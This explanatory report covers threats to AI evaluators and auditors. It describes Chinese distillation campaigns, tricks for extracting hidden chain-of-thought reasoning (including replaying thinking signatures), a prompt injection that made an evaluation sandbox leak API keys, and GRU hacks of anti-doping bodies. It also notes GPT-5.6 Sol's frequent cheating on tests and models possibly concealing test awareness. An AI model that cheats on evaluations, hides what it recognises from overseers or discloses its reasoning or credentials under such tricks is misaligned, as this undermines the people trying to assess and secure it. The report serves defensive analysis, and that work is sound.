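# Cybersecurity of AI evaluation and audit infrastructure against state-linked intruders

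## What AI evaluators hold and who wants it

Cybersecurity of AI evaluation and audit infrastructure means protecting the accounts, machines and records that third-party evaluators use to test advanced AI models. These evaluators are organisations separate from the companies that develop the models, and they concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They typically test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them. An evaluator that checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard is called an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so keeping secrets is part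 of an auditor's job. Because of that access, a foreign government, or a company close to one, can seek a developer's secrets from the auditor as well as from the developer.

The field of AI evaluation is small. METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. It is funded by donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts access and free usage from developers but no payment for its assessments. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity tests, and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in audits. Governments also have their own bodies, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes in a Google-supported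 study for the British defence think tank RUSI. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025 it has also been responsible for examining adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, which gives the states behind those systems their own reason to want its files.

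### Why customer access is not enough

If a model with its safeguards on, as customers use it, declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether it knows how. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and for the chain of thought, the model's raw written reasoning, which developers withhold from ordinary users. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this reasoning helps to distinguish a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a real limit of ability. Testing with prompts and answers alone can also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and it has a poor record at finding backdoors.

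When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR also received the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, answers to a questionnaire on risk and reports of incidents inside the company, all under a non-disclosure agreement. Even with this access, METR could not settle on one estimate of the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's frequent cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR concluded that a test of this kind could not establish whether later models were merely learning to evade the developer's monitors, and that doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

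Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo, which also had early access, found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than its predecessor to output statements that it was being tested. The model may have detected tests less often or only mentioned them less often, and its output alone can't show which.

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave researchers access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October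 that a METR team had started to receive this access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, though *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators employee-like access because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before it finishes the version that outsiders usually test. Whether or not this access improves safety, it exposes more of a developer's secrets to people who work for another organization, and may put some of those secrets on their laptops.

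### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort these arrangements into three access levels, which Hurel and colleagues adopt. Each level covers both what an evaluator may do with the model and what the developer tells the evaluator.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Inputs and outputs only, including versions with fewer safeguards | Basic: system prompt, topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API |
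| AL2, grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of output words; fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data | Substantial: evaluation methods, settings of the deployed model | The UK and US institutes' tests of safeguards, with classifier scores and details of safeguard design |
| AL3, white-box | Full internals, including activations and gradients | Comprehensive: make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | Reading a model's activations for signs of deliberate underperformance, so far on open models |

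The boundaries between access levels vary by scheme. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put it in AL2, so METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol could fall under either level. A security officer can learn rather little from the level alone about what a given evaluator holds.

Nearly all evaluators lack the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators received only black-box API access. A month later, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Testers often share a single API connection with a usage cap, and some now get days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Even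 AL3 does not require giving evaluators a copy, because they can study activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

A developer can cancel a stolen key as soon as it notices the loss, which is impossible with stolen model weights.

### What a thief would find

Anthropic does not publish some information because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training, but it gives this information to evaluators. Evaluators therefore hold some of the information that a rival would most want.

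API keys, the passwords programs use to call a model, are the easiest items for an intruder to use. METR, which grades its data by sensitivity, holds keys that give access to unreleased models, models without production safeguards and hidden chains of thought (METR, 2026). A state with such a key could run the model for as long as the key worked and make requests that the public version refuses, such as help with a cyberattack, an example given by Charnock and colleagues. It could also copy the model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers. Distillation requires many answers, so the usage caps that frustrate testers also limit a thief. The caps offer less protection where an evaluator runs tests on a large scale, as METR does.

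A hidden chain of thought is probably better material for distillation than a bare answer, because the copy can learn the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. Hurel and colleagues also list the chain of thought among the data that help an attacker find ways past a model's safeguards.

Model internals reveal a model's design. They consist of the weights, the architecture, the activations (the values computed while the model runs) and the gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights in training). Even the probabilities that a model assigns to its output words can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to activations and gradients might recover internal parameters and conceivably the weights themselves.

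Transcripts and test results show what an unreleased model can do. A state with its own AI programme could use them to get an expert assessment of its competitors without paying for the testing. Some transcripts are hazardous in themselves, since a record of biological testing may name specific pathogens. Others describe the scaffolding, which is the software used around a model to get its best performance.

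Lists of known weaknesses are most useful to someone who wants to misuse a model that is already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes documented vulnerabilities, along with details of how their safeguards work. Evaluators also find weaknesses that the developer did not know about. In work METR published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a similar result. An intruder who obtained such a finding could use it to exploit the flaw until the developer fixed it.

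The confidential company documents cover architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. A state that knew the training process might be able to build a comparable model without stealing the original, and it could use a release date to work out how long its own companies have to respond. METR (2026) restricts even the name of the developer whose unreleased model it is testing, presumably because someone who knew the name could guess that a launch was coming. For deeper audits, Brundage and colleagues would add board minutes, records of computing use, system access permissions and hardware configurations. An intruder could use the hardware configurations to plan a break-in at the developer.

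One evaluator may hold such material from several developers at once. METR's exercise in early 2026 involved four of them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists distinguish three aims: confidentiality (nobody reads data without permission), integrity (nobody alters data without permission) and availability (systems work when their owners need them). Discussions of evaluators' security tend to focus on confidentiality and on exfiltration, the copying of data out of a system without permission. Brundage and colleagues define security more broadly, to also include manipulation and disruption.

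An intruder who can edit transcripts or scores could make a dangerous model pass an evaluation, or make a safe one fail and so delay a competitor's release. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits may one day verify safety agreements between the United States and China. The motive for tampering may then grow, because each country would have an interest in the findings about its own companies. This threat remains an inference, since none of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues collect involves an altered verdict.

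Disruption has a clearer precedent. In May 2026 METR shut down nearly all its public-facing services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of an attack. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An outage of a few days in a window that short could ruin an evaluation, even if the attacker read no files.

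### Classes of attacker

Hurel and colleagues list states, criminal groups, commercial competitors and insiders as those who might deliberately exploit an evaluator's access. They concede that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical, and most of their examples come from fields other than evaluation. Amateurs belong at the bottom of the range of attackers, where the research organisation RAND also places them in its five Security Levels.

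An amateur works with published tools and leaked passwords, often out of curiosity. Criminals want something they can use or sell, such as a key to an expensive model. A competitor wants methods and results, and may get them by hiring someone who knows them. An insider does not need to break in, because the evaluator has already given them a password. These categories overlap in practice. In 2025 US prosecutors brought new charges of economic espionage and trade-secret theft against a former Google employee, an insider who had allegedly taken information about the company's AI supercomputing centres to benefit Chinese firms.

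A state can employ any of these people, and its intelligence service can stay hidden in a network for a year until a model of interest arrives. A criminal who finds nothing to sell within two weeks will usually move on.

States can also afford zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker and therefore unpatched. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy them for a test. An evaluator that installs every update the day it is released is still vulnerable to attacks that use them.

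Other routes avoid the evaluator's own defences. An intelligence service can recruit an employee, put pressure on one who has family in its territory, or have its own agent apply for a job. It can also go through a supplier. In August 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy large volumes of those companies' data. Hurel and colleagues do not attribute that theft to a state, and criminals can use the same route, but a state is better placed to choose a supplier in order to reach a particular evaluator. A state can also enter an office or hotel room, copy a laptop, or tamper with equipment on its way to the buyer.

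An evaluator cannot easily find out whether it would withstand such attacks. The usual check is a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Brundage and colleagues point out that if the experts succeed, real attackers of similar skill probably would too. But even if a team imitating a state fails, the state itself might succeed.

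## How China-linked actors have tried to obtain frontier models

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American frontier models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu in Chinese). According to the agencies, these companies have been querying versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok since at least late 2024 and training their own models on the answers. They used the same connections as paying customers, often under false names, so they did not have to break into a developer's network.

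Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the White House had issued a memorandum on the subject in April. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of trying to take proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Anthropic published the most detailed public account of the methods in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

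### How distillation works

AI companies routinely distil their own large models, called teachers, into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, called students. A company that wants to distil somebody else's model starts by writing prompts that use the abilities it wants to copy. In a typical example from Anthropic, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A single request like this looks harmless, but Anthropic recognised a campaign when variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

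The distiller saves each prompt with the teacher's answer, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to predict the rest one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the student assigns to the token in the teacher's answer. A token assigned a probability of 5% adds about 3 to the sum, and one assigned 90% adds about 0.1, so training mostly corrects the predictions that differ from the teacher's answers. After enough examples, the student answers new questions in a similar way to the teacher.

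A developer can distill its own model more efficiently than an outside customer can, because it can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A customer usually sees only the token chosen. Evaluators with grey-box access may also receive these probabilities, which an outside customer can't normally buy.

The teacher can also write problems and grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and receives a reward for good answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and Zhipu used Claude to judge its own models' outputs and score training data. Hiding Claude's chain of thought does little to prevent this, because the developer needs only the grades.

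The distiller does not obtain the teacher's weights, and the student may perform worse than the teacher and lacks its safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because the student picks up general reasoning. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect.

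### False accounts and transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe several ways Chinese companies get around such restrictions. The companies send some requests directly to a developer's API and others through cloud providers that also offer the model. They also use aggregators, which give access to many developers' models over one connection and automatically obscure who sent a request. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers, which lowers the cost of heavy use. When a developer blocks one of these routes, the companies' software switches to another.

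A grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" also passes on requests from customers in China. The operators open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses. One network that Anthropic found in early 2026 ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic could ban an account, but the operators would replace it.

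In *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, Dekker (2026) took apart one source of these accounts, a free tool that mass-produces accounts for Kiro, an Amazon programming product that runs on Claude. The tool imitates the browser details that Amazon's anti-bot checks expect, then combines the accounts into a single connection. Sellers in Chinese-language Telegram channels offer Claude access for as little as six cents on the dollar and advertise this type of account as suitable for distillation. Dekker shows that the supply exists but does not identify the buyers.

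Many proxy operators save their customers' conversations with Claude and can resell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect training data.

Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. It spread them over 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, as a light user might.

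The thieves who supply this market may have no connection to China. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers offered cheap Claude access, secretly gave its customers a different model, stole their Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. So if an ordinary criminal steals an evaluator's key, the evaluator can't assume the key will stay with criminals.

### Extracting hidden reasoning

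Developers withhold the raw chain of thought, so a distiller who wants it has to get the model to write it out. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but a student model can still learn from it.

Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that forced Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering. It used the transcripts to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen model. Another distiller told Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One company, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on those that worked.

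Moonshot and DeepSeek found a weakness in how Claude's API handles long conversations. The API gives the customer a "thinking signature" in place of the raw reasoning. The customer returns the signature with the next request, and Anthropic's system retrieves the reasoning so Claude can continue from it. The two companies saved signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text of the reasoning.

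Zhipu fed captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it before using it for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges of this kind in ten days in June 2026.

### The scale of the copying

The agencies put the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Anthropic's counts are more precise, but they cover only Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Named by the US agencies |
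|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 | Yes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 | No |
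| SenseTime | Not named | No count | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. The two totals cover different periods and Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is new copying rather than copying Anthropic would previously have missed. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

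It is less clear how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. But one cannot tell from the number of questions a company asked how good its model would have been without the answers. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

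Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies state that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI makes freely available.

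The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Anthropic's September account, however, the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models, and Zhipu was the company that tried to distil Fable. None of this undermines the main accusation, which Anthropic supports with its own records, but the advisory's individual entries are probably less reliable than its overall account.

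### The alleged role of the Chinese government

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that the Chinese AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". They give no reasons alongside either statement. American intelligence reports conventionally use "likely" to mean a probability of about 55 to 80 per cent, though the agencies may be using it more loosely here.

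A government that merely knows its companies are copying foreign models has only a weak link to the copying. In these passages, the agencies don't allege that the government ordered, paid for or helped with it. This matters to evaluators because a company acting on its own can rent fraudulent accounts but can't readily get an intelligence service to recruit an employee or tamper with a laptop.

Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that officials did not know everything the companies were doing. Among the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found surveillance footage from Chengdu, including from cameras outside military facilities. The user who uploaded it, who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military according to Anthropic, thought they were using Kimi. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. It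 is hard to believe that the Chinese government knowingly let its companies send such material to an American one.

The evidence against the companies themselves is much stronger. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

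Outsiders cannot verify most of this, because Anthropic describes the records without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that their distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations the day after the advisory appeared and urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance but said she had not read the reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

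In a longer response, the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, and complain that the advisory provided no evidence.

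The complaint has some merit, since a list of models is an allegation, not proof. The commerce ministry's defence of distillation is less relevant, because the American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate and object to the fraudulent access and the breach of the developers' terms. Chinese developers mostly publish their weights, so an American company can often distil a Chinese model without opening a false account.

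### Defences against distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers watch for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, new accounts that run at their limit from the start, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A network like Moonshot's, with a handful of requests a day from each account, would show few of these signs. The agencies therefore also want developers, cloud providers and aggregators to compare records to detect campaigns spread thinly over several platforms. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time.

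The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training, though they say distillers already have tools to check for such tampering. A safety evaluator may behave like a distiller, running a new account at its limit from the first hour and sending thousands of similar tasks, many of them asking for step-by-step reasoning. If a developer's software flagged the evaluator as a distiller, the evaluator could unknowingly receive degraded answers and underestimate the model. The developer can exempt the evaluator's account from such measures, but anyone who steals the account's key then benefits from the exemption.

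Anthropic has concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful. Editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the reasoning in a conversation is a common way to get Claude to reveal it, so new API accounts have been unable to do this since Fable 5.1. Users who show signs of reselling access or working from an unsupported country may have to verify their identity.

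In October, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave Anthropic's early estimate that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, expresses the same claim as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can only count the distillers it has recognised, so the true reduction could be smaller.

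Better protection for one model can also push distillers towards another. Zhipu wanted Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded its results. It then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic observed that Zhipu's employees chose those models because they judged the safeguards weaker.

### Insiders, phishing and break-ins

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged with economic espionage, took information about how to build the machines that train AI models, which a model's answers do not reveal. According to the US Justice Department, he began uploading confidential documents from Google's network to his personal cloud account in 2022, eventually taking thousands of pages. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still working at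 Google, he became involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors do not have to show that the government asked for the theft. The verdict is therefore strong evidence about Ding's intentions but rather weak evidence about China's. Ding took designs and software rather than model weights, but his method is still a warning for evaluators because he copied documents that his job allowed him to read.

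AI companies have also been targets of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had emailed its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user asking for help. The attachment would have installed malicious software that could take screenshots and copy data, but OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails before they reached the company's inboxes. OpenAI did not name a government agency behind the group. Earlier that year, the security firm Proofpoint had found the same software in emails to AI specialists at American companies, universities and government bodies.

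Intruders now also use AI models to carry out break-ins. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, and had broken into a small number of them. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm conducting legitimate tests. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, the use of AI to carry out attacks had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

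Anthropic links one espionage group to the Russian state. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, the group's AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer recognised it. The group targeted more than twenty organisations, including ministries, defence companies and think tanks. It also took over systems at three or more hotel Wi-Fi suppliers and used them to send malicious software to guests' phones and laptops. An evaluator whose staff work on sensitive material while travelling could be exposed in the same way, although Anthropic does not report that the group targeted any AI company.

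Anthropic's evidence on a group in the Chinese city of Changsha is more ambiguous. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates; one had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group's AI agents collected foreign military publications and searched network equipment for unknown flaws, finding more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. That many working zero-days would cost an evaluator at least $600,000 at the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted to Axios.

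Anthropic calls the operation espionage and considers the collection consistent with state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a state employer. The group's hands-on intrusions all targeted victims inside China, which is odd for people spying for the Chinese state. They may have been freelancers, or students practising for a career.

### Why an evaluator's key would suit a distiller

None of these campaigns is known to have involved a state breaking into an AI evaluator. In the closest case in Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously stolen from hotel booking platforms planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. The instructions caused the sandbox to disclose its credentials, including API keys for several developers' models.

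The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to obtain a pre-release version of Claude, but it tried more than a dozen methods and all of them failed. Other people have had more success. Thieves took an API key from METR, and outsiders gained access to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview model through a vendor.

The campaigns against Claude give good reason to think a distiller would want an evaluator's key, though this is only an inference. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba worked hard to extract reasoning that METR and some other evaluators receive by agreement. A distiller with such an evaluator's key would not need to trick the model. If Anthropic's October estimate is right, the tricks now yield a tenth or a hundredth of what they did, which makes authorised access to the reasoning more valuable by comparison.

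A loose usage limit would make an evaluator's key more attractive to distillers. They have had to manage thousands of accounts partly because each one can send only so many requests before it hits a cap or attracts attention. An evaluator's normal traffic is already heavy, automated and repetitive. Anthropic notes that use of a stolen key appears under its owner's name, so a distiller's requests could pass for more tests. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that distillers would highly value a key to an unreleased model.

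There are reasons to doubt that distillers are targeting evaluators yet. Anthropic has not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public, and Zhipu moved to an easier target when it met resistance. Distillers can still learn a great deal from models that anyone can pay to use. A key stolen from an evaluator is also easy to lose, because the developer knows whose it is and the evaluator can compare the developer's records with its own and notice requests it never made. If the key stops working, the thief has no pool of 20,000 accounts to fall back on.

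Anthropic found in its own research that distillation produces significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested, but it does not say how many fewer. If a modest number of exchanges with the full reasoning attached is enough for distillation, a key that works for a single weekend could be worth stealing.

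## Intrusions into inspection bodies in other fields

State intruders have targeted inspection bodies in other fields since at least 2016, when the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, stole athletes' medical records from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). In 2018 four GRU officers tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from a hired car parked next to it, with an antenna in the boot. In January 2024 an intruder whom nobody has publicly identified broke into a system where CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, kept security assessments of chemical plants. Like an AI evaluator, each of these bodies held confidential information about many people or organisations in one place.

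Much of the public record of the first two cases comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of seven GRU officers, made public in October 2018. No court has tested the charges, but other sources support them. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*, issued the same day, gives a British assessment that the GRU was "almost certainly" responsible for the hacking group that WADA had blamed, and Dutch intelligence found further evidence on the officers' equipment.

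### The World Anti-Doping Agency, 2016

WADA coordinates drug testing in sport from its headquarters in Montreal. Its database, ADAMS, holds test results and location information for nearly 30,000 athletes. It also records therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take an otherwise banned medicine for a medical condition.

On 18 July 2016, an investigator appointed by WADA reported that the Russian state had subverted drug tests around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA recommended excluding Russia's team from that summer's Games in Rio de Janeiro, and sports bodies eventually barred 111 Russian athletes. According to the indictment, someone began scanning WADA's network for weak points on the day the report came out. Prosecutors allege that the GRU wanted to discredit and retaliate against the officials who had exposed the doping.

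The GRU's officers began with phishing. They registered web addresses almost identical to WADA's, one with "rn" in place of "m". On 4 August they emailed eleven WADA employees in the name of its chief technology officer, and about four clicked a link that stole their login details. Five days later, an email telling staff to update their Cisco software deceived at least one more. WADA (2016) also reported that somebody had obtained the ADAMS password of Yuliya Stepanova, the key whistleblower on Russian doping. Because ADAMS records athletes' whereabouts, the theft could have put her in physical danger.

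When stolen passwords did not give the GRU enough access, it used close-access operations, in which hackers travel to the target and attack its network from nearby, usually over Wi-Fi. Two officers, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, flew to Rio during the Games. A colleague who supported them remotely researched the hotel chain where anti-doping officials were staying and ways to break into its routers. On 19 August an official of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) logged into ADAMS from Brazil. The GRU captured the official's username and password and used them, along with the same official's second set of credentials, to export large amounts of data on 29 August and 6 September.

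In a statement of 5 October 2016, included in the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016), WADA attributed the stolen credentials to phishing emails. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* instead attributes them to the Wi-Fi operation in Rio. The American account is later and draws on equipment seized from the officers, so it is probably better, but the indictment does not explain exactly how the officers captured the password.

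According to both sources, the intruders got in through a partner. WADA had created a separate ADAMS account for the Rio Games and given the IOC full authority over it, including the power to issue logins. The data could therefore have been stolen even if no WADA employee had fallen for a phishing email. The separate account also limited the loss, because it gave access only to information about athletes at the Games.

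WADA learned of the intrusion on 13 September, when a group calling itself Fancy Bear published the first records. By then the intruders had been using the account for nineteen days. WADA closed all the Rio accounts that day, switched off the self-service password reset and began keeping more detailed logs. It found out only because the intruders published the records, so a state that just wanted to read them might have continued for much longer.

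The Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport, Canada's anti-doping agency, detected its intruders partly by luck. Morenets and Serebriakov had followed anti-doping officials to a conference in Lausanne, where they broke into a hotel's Wi-Fi and used it to get into a Canadian official's laptop. The next day the official found a sent email that he or she had not written, with the sign-off "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". But the GRU stayed in the agency's network in Canada for another five weeks, until the agency took the network offline.

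In the same campaign, the GRU stole the contents of a mailbox at the American anti-doping agency, USADA, using a password stolen from an official who was working over hotel Wi-Fi in Rio. The mailbox contained more than 90,000 messages, including summaries of athletes' test results. The GRU then tried the official's credentials on 33 other USADA systems, but all the attempts failed.

### What the GRU did with the files

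By May 2018 the group had published records of nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. It listed the athletes by nationality and sport, included diagnoses such as attention deficit disorder for some, and presented legitimate medical exemptions as proof of doping. It also contacted about 186 reporters. In its emails, it required only that reporters name the group and later send a link to the story. One reporter tried to arrange a right of first refusal on all future leaks and suggested keywords for searching the stolen documents.

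Vladimir Putin disapproved of the hackers but said they had helped to reveal athletes' use of banned medicines, according to an Associated Press report that Tripwire quotes. This suited the Russian government's argument that doping was not only a Russian problem.

Russia could also have learned from some of the thefts what the inspectors were about to do. In January 2017 the GRU got into the computers of at least four officials at the IAAF, the world athletics federation, three weeks before the federation was due to make a recommendation on readmitting Russia. The GRU could record the officials' keystrokes and monitor their Skype conversations. It had also downloaded more than a hundred documents about the Russian doping investigations from a computer at FIFA, football's governing body, which had just announced its own inquiry into Russian players.

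The group exposed informants and open investigations when it published material from the athletics federation that July. Sebastian Coe, the federation's president, said this put those people at risk (IAAF, 2017). An AI evaluator that interviews a developer's employees in confidence has similar sources to protect.

### Altered copies of real records

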